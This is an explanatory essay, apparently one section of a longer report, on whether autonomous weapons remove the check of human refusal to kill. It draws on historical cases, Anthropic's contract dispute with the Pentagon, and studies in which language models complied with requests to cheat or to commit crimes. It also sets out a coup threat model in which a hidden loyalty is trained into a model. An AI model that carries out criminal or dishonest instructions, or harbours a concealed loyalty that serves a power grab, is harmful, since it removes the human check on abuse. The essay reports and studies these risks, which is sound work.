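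Thompson's crew numbered three, however, and the company on the ground about 100. Some of those soldiers killed nobody, but they did not openly protest or complain to their superiors later. Arkin could fairly answer that robots with a working governor would have spared the whole village, though that depends on the information their commanders gave them. The company's captain had told his men that anyone still in the hamlet that morning would probably be Viet Cong or a sympathizer, and robots with the same information might have killed everyone.

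The army charged 26 men but convicted only Calley, who served three and a half years under house arrest. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee tried to have Thompson court-martialed for turning his guns on American troops. Fellow officers shunned him as a turncoat, according to an account published by the U.S. Department of Defense. During the cover-up, the army gave him the Distinguished Flying Cross with a citation that explained the rescue of a child by inventing a crossfire. He threw the citation away. A young soldier watching in those first years would have learned that it was safer to keep quiet. The army did not award Thompson and his crew the Soldier's Medal for what they had really done until 1998. He also lectured at the military academies.

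### General Xu before Tiananmen

In May 1989 the Chinese leadership decided to impose martial law on Beijing, where student protesters had occupied Tiananmen Square. It ordered Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the prestigious 38th Group Army, to send his troops into the city. Xu passed the order on to his officers but told his superiors that he would not lead the operation himself.

Xu's own explanation became public in November 2025, when a six-hour video of his court-martial appeared online, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to March 17, 1990, and gives the charge as disobeying a martial law order. Xu told the court that the students were mixed in with the general public, that sending armed troops against civilians would lead to chaos and bloodshed,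 and that a commander who carried out martial law badly would go down as "a sinner in history". The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* attributes his refusal to both conscience and professional judgment.

Planning software might have supplied the professional judgment by predicting bloodshed and advising against the operation. But it would not have dreaded being a sinner in history, and it would have had no further reason to object if its superiors had accepted the bloodshed.

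Xu lost his command and reportedly spent five years in prison for refusing, but his refusal did not prevent the massacre. The 38th Group Army entered Beijing under another commander, and on June 3 and 4 soldiers killed hundreds of people, by some estimates thousands. The leadership needed only one willing general to replace Xu, but it would have had much more trouble replacing the soldiers if they had refused too. This suggests that the number of people who must cooperate matters at least as much as the courage of any one of them, and autonomous weapons reduce that number.

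### Reserve Police Battalion 101

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the crimes of a German police battalion in occupied Poland, mainly from interrogations by West German prosecutors in the 1960s. The battalion had about 500 men, most of them middle-aged and working-class, from Hamburg. They were too old for frontline service, and few were fanatical Nazis.

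On July 13, 1942, outside the village of Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp tearfully ordered the men of Germany's Reserve Police Battalion 101 to round up the Jews, send the men who were fit for work to a camp, and shoot everyone else. He then made an unusual offer: any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. About a dozen did. The rest of the battalion carried out the operation, and by evening it had shot about 1,500 people.

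More men dropped out once the shooting began. Some asked for other duties, and others hid or deliberately missed. Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 percent of those assigned to the firing squads avoided killing, so at least 80 percent kept shooting. Over the following months, the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced about 45,000 more onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

These men could not plausibly claim they had no choice, because Trapp protected those who stepped out. Browning also notes that in decades of postwar trials, no defendant had documented a case of severe punishment for refusing to shoot unarmed civilians. He attributes much of the killing to conformity, since a man who stepped out left an ugly job to his comrades. Most of the men who refused said they were too weak to shoot, which let them avoid accusing the others of murder.

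Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same records but disagreed with Browning, arguing in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed because antisemitism had convinced them it was right. If Browning is correct, the men believed the killing was wrong but gave in to pressure from the group, which a machine would not feel. Both accounts give little reason to rely on conscience to stop a genocide.

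Still, the killing disturbed many of the men, who came back from Józefów shaken and angry and drank heavily. In later operations the battalion left much of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited in the Soviet Union, while its own men cleared the ghettos and filled the trains. The SS also turned to gas partly out of concern for the shooters' nerves. Critics of autonomous weapons can cite this as evidence that human reluctance makes mass murder harder for a regime, though the Nazi regime overcame that reluctance with alcohol, a division of labor and fairly simple technology.

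### Marshall's figures and the 2006 survey

Famous cases don't show what the average soldier does. S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian, made the best-known attempt to find out. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that on average no more than 15 percent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy during a battle, though he thought the share might reach 25 percent in the most aggressive companies. He believed many held back because they had grown up in a society that taught them killing was wrong. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, built on Marshall's work in *On Killing* (1995), and campaigners draw on Grossman when they say people have a deep resistance to killing.

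Historians distrust Marshall's numbers. He said they came from group interviews with about 400 companies soon after combat. In a 1988 article, the military historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no tallies of who fired. An assistant who sat in on many of the interviews could not remember Marshall asking who had fired. Marshall also gave inconsistent figures for the number of companies. Spiller concluded that Marshall had probably invented the systematic data. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian officers filled in during the same war, and found that the officers were more likely to complain of soldiers firing too much than too little.

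Even an accurate count would not have measured conscience, because an infantryman may hold his fire when he cannot see a target or does not want to reveal his position. After the army introduced more realistic training, Marshall reported that 55 percent of men fired in the Korean War, and Grossman gives a rate of 90 percent or more for Vietnam. Marshall's figures are widely doubted, but if they and Grossman's are right, armies learned to remove most of the resistance to firing decades before they had robots, which weakens the critics' case.

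The official survey that Arkin cites has better data. In 2006, an Army mental health team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, mostly from combat units.

| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it will save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
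| I would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |

About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Those who had high levels of anger, had seen a lot of combat or had screened positive for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to say so. This supports Arkin's view that strong emotion makes soldiers more dangerous to civilians.

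The survey supports Arkin's larger conclusion less well. Most of the mistreatment that respondents admitted was damage to property, and about 90 percent reported no mistreatment, although some of them were presumably lying. Many of that 90 percent did not agree that noncombatants deserve respect, so soldiers' stated views of civilians are a poor guide to how they treat them. The results Arkin lists also concern mistreatment and reporting, and do not show how many soldiers would refuse an order to kill civilians. The figures on reporting suggest that few would act like Thompson, who risked his career to stop his own side.

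### When security forces defect

Research on uprisings comes closer to measuring refusal on a large scale. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent.

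Defection is part of their explanation, because campaigns that win over the security forces are much more likely to succeed. They count it only when the security forces largely stop carrying out the government's orders. Nonviolent campaigns tend to attract more people, from more parts of society, so a soldier is more likely to have a cousin or a former teacher in the crowd. Shooting at unarmed people is also harder to justify than shooting at rebels who shoot back.

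In the Philippine uprising of 1986, soldiers refused orders to attack, but the motives for turning against the government seem to have been mixed. President Ferdinand Marcos sent marines in armored vehicles against a rebel camp in Manila. Crowds of civilians, with nuns at the front, blocked the road, and the marines would not drive through them. Helicopter crews ordered to attack the camp landed there and joined the rebels. Marcos fled the country within days. But the revolt had started when his defense minister and a senior general turned against him after Marcos discovered a coup plot, so their decision is hard to credit to conscience.

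The statistics cannot separate these motives, and the defections may be a result of the campaign's success rather than its cause, since soldiers who expect a government to fall have good reason to abandon it first. A very large crowd might also produce both the defections and the success. Defection is far from automatic. In Bahrain in 2011, the Sunni monarchy's security forces, many of them foreign recruits, stayed obedient when facing mostly Shia protesters.

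A soldier who lowers his rifle because he fears a trial under the next government spares as many people in the crowd as one who lowers it out of pity. An autonomous weapon would have neither motive. The research therefore supports a broader worry than the loss of conscience, namely that rulers with such weapons would no longer depend on people who can change sides for any reason.

### Amodei's argument about a drone army

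Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this worry to the United States in 2026. Asked in an interview what would prevent an authoritarian takeover inside a democracy, he said that constitutional protections depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". He feared that swarms of autonomous drones might not provide that protection, as Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* reports. In an essay that January, he had worried about too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he asked "who can say no" if one person, or a few, coordinated an army of 10 million drones.

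This version of the argument depends less on historical evidence than the claim that most soldiers are reluctant to kill. A president who wanted to use the army to stay in office illegally would need the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom might refuse, warn Congress or call a journalist. Nobody knows beforehand which of them would, and that uncertainty alone might discourage the attempt.

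The protection that soldiers' consciences provide is already under strain. In November 2025 a group of Democratic lawmakers made a video reminding members of the military of their duty to disobey illegal orders. Salon reports that the Justice Department tried and failed to indict them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demoted one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired fighter pilot, and cut his pay, until a judge blocked the punishment. Troops who hear about such cases may become more obedient even if the military never buys autonomous drones.

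Amodei also argues that today's AI is too unreliable for such weapons and might shoot civilians or friendly troops. This is the main argument in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), although that text also mentions the "critical judgment" of professional soldiers. Better technology could fix the reliability problem, but it would make the problem of illegal orders worse, because if a drone army carried out every command perfectly, nobody could stop an illegal one.

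### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the military from using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept such language. Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

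The Pentagon argued that it already obeyed the law and that a supplier should not add conditions. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, said the department would never conduct mass surveillance in violation of the Fourth Amendment because it was illegal, as Reason (2026) reported. The magazine replied that governments sometimes break the law. An official also said the department's own rules already forbade leaving human judgment entirely out of decisions to kill, which would make Anthropic's clause on weapons redundant. However, a contract binds the department more firmly than its own rules, which it can rewrite without asking its suppliers.

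Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

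The same fear of a mistaken refusal could make commanders reluctant to accept Arkin's governor.

The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. On October 13 the company asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

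Some critics of the military think Amodei has received too much credit. The newsletter Nonzero points out that he does not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle and has written that they have "legitimate uses in defending democracy". He thinks they need more reliable technology and proper safeguards first. Nonzero also says he seems to have accepted the use of Claude in the American attack on Venezuela, which it considers plainly illegal. Amodei is open about much of this. He said in his February statement that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, and that Anthropic has never objected to a particular military operation.

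The criticism is fair, but it does not refute his argument about illegal orders, which a supporter of autonomous weapons can accept. Still, his limits protect less than his admirers suppose. In June he told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He said that such use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. Those lines require a person to take part in the decision to kill, but they do not prevent that person from making a terrible decision.

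Anthropic's refusal had roughly the same immediate effect as General Xu's. The government turned to someone more willing, OpenAI. Only a handful of companies make the most capable models, so a ruler would need to persuade far fewer companies than soldiers.

### Coups without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought developed the domestic argument furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They observe that anyone seizing power has so far needed many helpers, including soldiers to use force and officials to keep the state running. Advanced AI could remove the need for these helpers' consent by doing much of their work.

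They describe several ways a takeover could happen. A head of state might order AI systems that are loyal to him personally, and justify them as more efficient or more secure. Someone inside an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would then pass to every weapon or agency that used it. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover better than anyone else could. The hidden loyalty would be especially hard to guard against, because the army might pass every inspection and still be loyal to someone else.

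Human soldiers are a weaker defense against coups than this suggests. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Soldiers carried out most of the attempts. A plotter usually needs only a few units if the rest of the army stays in its barracks, and many officers wait to see who is winning. But soldiers have also defeated coups. In Moscow in August 1991, hard-liners who had detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed.

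Machines might do better than people here if their makers wanted them to. Davidson and his coauthors recommend that developers and governments build AI systems that refuse to help with coups. They also recommend letting outsiders test the systems for hidden loyalties and preventing any one person from controlling them. An army of such machines could be safer than one whose officers have political ambitions, at least until a would-be dictator replaced the machines with more obedient ones.

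Nobody knows how often soldiers refuse orders, so nobody can say how much protection a country would lose by giving up human soldiers. Thompson, Xu, and the Soviet officers Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, whose caution may have helped avert nuclear war, are famous because what they did was unusual and somebody recorded it, but a conscript who aims over a protester's head leaves no record. We have something closer to a rate for Battalion 101, but only because prosecutors questioned its men 20 years later, and we can't estimate the rate for armies in general from one battalion during a genocide. These cases show that some people refuse even at great personal risk, and that refusing can save lives, as it saved the 11 villagers at the bunker. Rulers also seem to expect refusal, which would help explain why they recruit foreigners to police their own citizens.

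## Experiments on delegating harm to machines

In a laboratory, unlike in a war, researchers can make the same improper request of hundreds of people and count the refusals, though they can ethically request only something minor.

Autonomous weapons could weaken the moral check on killing in two ways. People may ask for worse things when a machine will do them, and machines may carry out requests that people would refuse. Either effect could weaken the check without the other. For example, if commanders gave robots exactly the orders they now give soldiers, and the robots never refused, more of the bad orders would end in killing. Psychologists expect both effects because most people are reluctant to do things that would make them see themselves as dishonest or cruel. Someone who delegates the act may feel less of that reluctance, and a machine has none.

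### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested both effects in 13 experiments. Many used a standard test of honesty, in which participants see ten rolls of a die, report them, and earn one cent for each point they report. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but cheating in this game predicts real misconduct, such as riding public transport without paying.

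Nearly 1,400 Americans took part in the first two studies. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others left the reporting to simple software, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Software with explicit rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
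| Software trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| Software with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results probably differ because vague instructions are easier to excuse. Someone who writes a rule has to state that a one should be reported as a six, while someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to put the lie into words. The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the temptation, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, and people who set it at random would have chosen that one about 14 percent of the time. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how high the reported numbers were, so the effect does not depend on that definition of honesty.

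Military software could offer similar choices. Arkin's ethical governor, with its written table of acceptable civilian harm, is closest to the explicit rules. A weapon that learns its targets from examples, or pursues a goal such as clearing an area, would let its users give vaguer instructions. If officers react as these participants did, they may ask such a weapon to do things they would not put in writing.

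The first two studies had no human assistants, so they could not show whether people ask for worse behavior from machines in particular or from anyone acting on their behalf. In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain English, once for a person and once for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no sign that people asked the model to cheat more than they asked the person to.

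A similar experiment about taxes did find a small difference. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35 percent tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross. On average they wanted a human assistant to declare 85 percent of the income and a machine to declare 83 percent.

There is little evidence that people using ordinary language make worse requests of machines than of other people. An officer can be vague with soldiers too, as the captain at My Lai was.

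People can also get the result they want by choosing who receives the order. In a supplementary experiment, participants picked an assistant after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest assistants, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A government that wanted obedient weapons could similarly choose them based on their past behavior.

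### Requests that people refused

People and machines differed much more in how they carried out the requests. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people as assistants and gave the same instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Nearly all the assistants, human and machine, were honest when asked to be. When asked to cheat fully by reporting a six every time, GPT-4 almost always complied, but about half of the people refused, even though they could earn five cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted.

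Three other models gave similar results. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of the requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. The wording of the requests did not explain the gap between machines and people, since it remained when people received instructions meant for machines and machines received instructions meant for people. In the tax experiment, where cheating took money from the Red Cross, the machines complied with about 60 percent of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, people fully complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating.

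This is good evidence that a machine can remove a restraint that people would provide, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to what would happen in war. A participant who refused gave up at most 50 cents, while a soldier who refuses, after months of training in obedience, may face a court-martial and the contempt of his comrades. Even in Reserve Police Battalion 101, where men could refuse with few consequences, most kept shooting. On the other hand, shooting a child is far worse than misreporting a die roll, and some soldiers who would cheat at dice would refuse to shoot one.

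### Warnings and newer models

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse by adding warnings, known as guardrails. They wrote a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each warning either at the end of the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model and that users do not see.

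GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it received. In the die-roll task, the three newer models usually kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, the milder reminders also worked when they were in the user's message, except with Llama.

The researchers acknowledge that the user's message is an awkward place for a ban, because someone who wants a machine to cheat is unlikely to add a sentence forbidding it. A legislature that wanted to restrain an army's robots would need a ban that commanders could not remove. That would be closer to a ban in the system prompt, which worked less well. Arkin's governor would avoid this particular problem, since separate software would check each attack.

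These models are now old, and the guardrail tests date from January 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on current models, but related work suggests that newer models differ widely in how readily they follow harmful instructions. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models that were told to protect a company's profits, even if that meant breaking the law or endangering people. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so consistently. The four that resisted were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

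Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with nearly every request to cheat at dice, so a model that lies about dice for a few cents may still refuse to help with a serious crime, as many people would. But most of the 16 models did help, so a crime's seriousness does not reliably make a model refuse.

Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which none of the four in the dice experiments was designed to do. This may make them more honest. According to *Think Before You Lie* (2026), models give more honest answers when they reason first, and the effect grows the longer they reason. But also according to the paper, a model can imitate moral deliberation without real moral competence. Longer reasoning might help a system that plans operations over several hours, but a drone in the last seconds of an attack has no time for it. Software that only recognizes tanks cannot understand that an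 order is criminal, so better training in ethics would not help.

### When delegation improves behavior

Leaving decisions to a machine can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) had groups of six play a game about preventing a shared loss. Each player started with 40 units of money and could pay zero, two or four units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. Players kept what they had left if the fund reached 120 units; otherwise, they had a 90 percent chance of losing it. The group would succeed if everyone paid two units each round, but each player could save money by letting the others pay.

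When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each player chose one of five ready-made programs to play instead, 13 of 15 groups did, and when players configured a program themselves, 7 of 8 did. The number of groups was small, and two more successes among the human groups would have nearly closed the gap. Groups that mixed people with programs succeeded about as often as people alone.

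The programs may have helped by committing players to a plan. Someone who had chosen a cooperative program could not stop paying halfway through out of greed, or to get back at a player who had paid nothing. This supports Arkin's argument that robots would be free of anger and the desire for revenge. But the benefit may come more from planning than from machines. Fernández Domingos and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people acted more fairly when they programmed machines to act for them, but they acted just as fairly without machines when they had to decide all their moves in advance. If planning matters more, an army could get some of the same benefit by giving human soldiers strict rules of engagement.

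Other studies they review found that machines made people behave worse. In one, people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. The game also differs from war because all its players benefit if the plan succeeds, and nobody outside the group suffers. When the plan is to kill someone, a machine that sticks to it leaves no chance for a person to change their mind.

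### Killing ladybugs from another room

An autonomous weapon can also keep the person who launches it far from the killing. Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, tested whether distance by itself makes killing easier. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that his team gave each of 317 students ten ladybugs in clear plastic capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up. The students had to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine, and could kill all ten. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died.

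CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) describes an experiment in which students used a machine to kill ladybugs. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from another room and watched over a video link. Those in the other room killed more ladybugs, and it made little difference whether they believed the machine was in California or Virginia. If people respond similarly in war, remote-controlled drones have already produced most of the effect of distance. Autonomous weapons would add another kind of separation, because the person who launches one does not have to decide on each death or even watch.

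Rutchick chose ladybugs because everyone likes them, but hardly anyone is as reluctant to kill a ladybug as to kill a person. The effect of distance could be weaker with human victims, or stronger because there is more reluctance to overcome.

In other experiments, people became harsher when they thought less of the victim. *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing* (Webber, 2014) describes a 1975 study by the psychologist Albert Bandura and colleagues, whose participants thought they were testing electric shocks as a punishment. Participants who had overheard a researcher call the people receiving the shocks "an animalistic, rotten bunch" punished them more severely, especially when a group shared the responsibility. In Webber's own experiments, people killed more insects, and felt less guilty about it, when the insects seemed less human. An operator who knows a target only as a symbol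 on a map may feel little reluctance, even if the target is close by.

### The strain on drone crews

Drone crews are far from their targets but often know a great deal about them. In Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), the psychiatry researcher Seth Norrholm says that crews may follow someone for weeks or months, and may see him play soccer and eat with other people, before they are ordered to kill him. The students in Rutchick's experiment also had a video link, but their target was a ladybug in a capsule, so they could not get to know it in this way.

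Most drone crew members do react to killing. In a US Air Force study reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 74 percent of the drone pilots interviewed described an emotional reaction to their first strike. *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (Lee, 2019) quotes a British drone crew member who had also killed from conventional aircraft and was surprised to have the same physical reaction, a dry mouth and a sick feeling.

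Whether drone crews suffer more psychologically than others depends on whom they are compared with. Norrholm's 2023 review found more psychiatric symptoms among them than among crews who fly aboard their aircraft. But *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) found that US Army drone operators were 34 percent less likely than other enlisted soldiers to be diagnosed with the disorder, after adjustment for differences such as age and combat experience. Many of these operators only carry out surveillance, and the army also screened them less often, so it may have missed some cases. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) studied 41 Israeli operators, whose average depression and anxiety scores were below the levels that suggest a disorder. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to compare drone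 crews with other aircrew and report by December 2026.

The causes of the strain are better evidence about conscience than its rates. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, surveyed about 370 people in American drone units about moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's moral standards. Moral injury was most strongly associated with events that involved noncombatants or for which respondents felt responsible. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, found that the number of events in which bystanders died helped predict who had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Working more than 50 hours a week was also associated with these symptoms, so some of the strain may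 be ordinary exhaustion.

The Ukrainian pilots Terajima (2026) interviewed for *You try not to look at the face* had found ways to limit such distress and keep killing. Dmytro Havinskyi never looked at a Russian soldier's face before an attack because he feared he would remember it forever. Afterward he remembered the killing like a scary film, though something still lingered. Serhii thinks he killed about 130 people, and sometimes reflects that his home village has only 300 or 400 people. Mariia called killing Russian soldiers "a joy" and described the excitement as a way of protecting herself. These pilots were defending their country against an invasion, so they had good reasons not to hold back. But their experience shows that people can feel distress at killing, or learn to avoid it, and still fire.

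Autonomous weapons could spare crews much of this suffering, which is a real argument for them. But a crew member who watches bystanders die is also well placed to report the deaths, or to ask a commander to call off the next strike.

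## Surveys on support for war, autonomous weapons and nuclear strikes

Voters could restrain a government even if all its soldiers obeyed orders, because an elected leader who starts an unpopular war may lose office. Dawes and Sharkey both expect robots to weaken this restraint. Surveys can test whether people object to killing foreigners, and whether they are more likely to support a war when their own soldiers are safe.

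### Soldiers' deaths as a cost of war

Political scientists often describe war as a failure to make a deal. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer, and the more they would lose, the more such settlements exist. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that nuclear weapons may prevent wars by making them ruinous, while drones may encourage wars by reducing the losses a country expects, at least against an enemy who cannot hit back. (James Igoe Walsh is a political scientist, not the AI researcher Toby Walsh.)

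In a democracy, soldiers' deaths are a major reason wars hurt governments politically. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties rose, steeply at first and then more slowly. Two aircraft losses over Bosnia in 1995 show how having a pilot aboard affects the attention a loss attracts. The American pilot Scott O'Grady was shot down and evaded capture for six days, and his rescue became a major media event. A Predator drone that enemy forces shot down that August attracted much less attention.

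Scholars disagree about how much casualties reduce public support for war. James Burk found that public support for the mission in Somalia had dropped before the 1993 battle that killed 18 American soldiers, though many people believe those deaths destroyed that support. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that Americans tolerate casualties if they expect to win and think the war is justified. It is even harder to tell how many wars the fear of casualties has prevented, since a president who decides against a war may have had other reasons.

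Researchers therefore use survey experiments. They write several versions of a story that differ in one detail, such as the weapon, and randomly give each participant one version. Random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics and everything else, so if one group is more supportive, the detail is probably the reason. An ordinary poll cannot show this, because people who approve of drone strikes may approve of air strikes in general.

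### Drones, bombers and paratroopers

Walsh and Schulzke asked Americans to read a mock news story about al Qaeda training camps in Yemen. In one version the United States planned to attack the camps with drones, in another with bombs dropped from crewed airplanes, and in a third with paratroopers. Participants rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". The researchers ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 adults and again on 1,202 people from an online labor market.

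Removing the risk to soldiers raised support, but not by much. In the representative sample, the odds that a respondent gave the attack the fullest support were about 28 percent lower when it used paratroopers instead of drones, after adjusting for differences such as age and party. Many people supported the attack however it was carried out. Drones were no more popular than crewed airplanes, probably because Americans are used to their pilots nearly always returning from war.

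Participants expected more American casualties in the paratrooper attack, but thought all three attacks were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. The safety of American troops therefore seems to explain the preference for drones. Walsh and Schulzke doubt that such a small difference would often decide whether the country goes to war, since presidents sometimes fight without majority support.

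Even this small effect may come from the design of the experiment. People who read that the army is sending drones may guess that the target is too dangerous for soldiers, and so picture a different conflict than people who read about paratroopers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, removed this clue by telling participants that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. In three experiments, support for drones and ground troops no longer differed.

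A survey of 2,148 Americans in November 2015 also suggests that safer weapons change how people want to fight more than whether they want to. *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that 58 percent chose drones when enemy air defenses threatened American crews, compared with 23 percent when crews were safe. The share who wanted no strike at all hardly changed. When the target had little value to national security, people tended to reject both drone strikes and strikes by crewed aircraft, which counts against the fear that drones make the public careless about trivial wars. The researchers estimated that a preference for drones might raise approval of air strikes by 10 to 15 percent, which could still matter when the country is evenly divided.

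These results weaken the argument about the threshold for war, but they do not refute it. Horowitz found in a 2016 survey experiment that Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons when doing so would protect American troops. People may care more about their soldiers' safety when they choose weapons than when they decide whether a war is worth fighting.

### Concern for foreign civilians

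Several experiments found that Americans care about foreign civilians as well as their own soldiers. This matters because voters who worried only about their own soldiers would still be a check on war, but hardly a moral check on killing foreigners. In an earlier study by James Igoe Walsh, described in The American Prospect, possible civilian deaths reduced support for an attack more than possible American military deaths did. The sample was not random, so the difference may not hold for the whole country. Just Security reports a similar finding by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, that support for drone strikes falls greatly when the question mentions civilian casualties.

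In one of Walsh and Schulzke's later experiments, participants gave more weight to civilian deaths when no American soldiers were at risk. Perhaps people excuse civilian deaths more readily when the alternative is losing their own troops. This supports Arkin's view that robots can take more care than soldiers, since voters might hold an army of robots to a stricter standard.

Another of their experiments bears on Dawes's prediction that governments will use ethical governors to quiet moral protest. Some participants first read that an attack would probably kill few civilians, while others read that it would probably kill many. Both groups then read the same account of the results, and those who had expected few deaths reacted more negatively. A government that promised its robots would kill few civilians might therefore face more anger when they did kill civilians, but only if the public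 learned about the deaths. Walsh and Schulzke note that the US government has been reluctant to release figures on its drone strikes.

### Shooting down a machine

An uncrewed weapon also changes how the enemy responds. In a 2016 experiment, CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, participants imagined a territorial dispute between another state and their own country or a close ally. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

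| Proposed action | Americans who approved, drone version | Americans who approved, crewed version |
|---|---|---|
| Send aircraft into the disputed territory | about 52% | about 42% |
| Shoot down the other country's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| Shoot down the next enemy plane after losing one's own aircraft | 23% | 64% |

The American sample was small, at 259 people, but 656 respondents with more expertise gave similar answers. Nearly half of those 656 had served in the military. A separate sample of 263 Indians was also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but the type of aircraft made no statistically significant difference to their answers on the other two questions.

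People were more willing to send a drone into danger than a crewed aircraft, and more willing to destroy an enemy's drone, but much less willing to retaliate for the loss of one. Drones might therefore cause more confrontations but fewer wars. This is reassuring when a single drone is lost, but less so if governments grow used to small attacks and one of them eventually kills someone.

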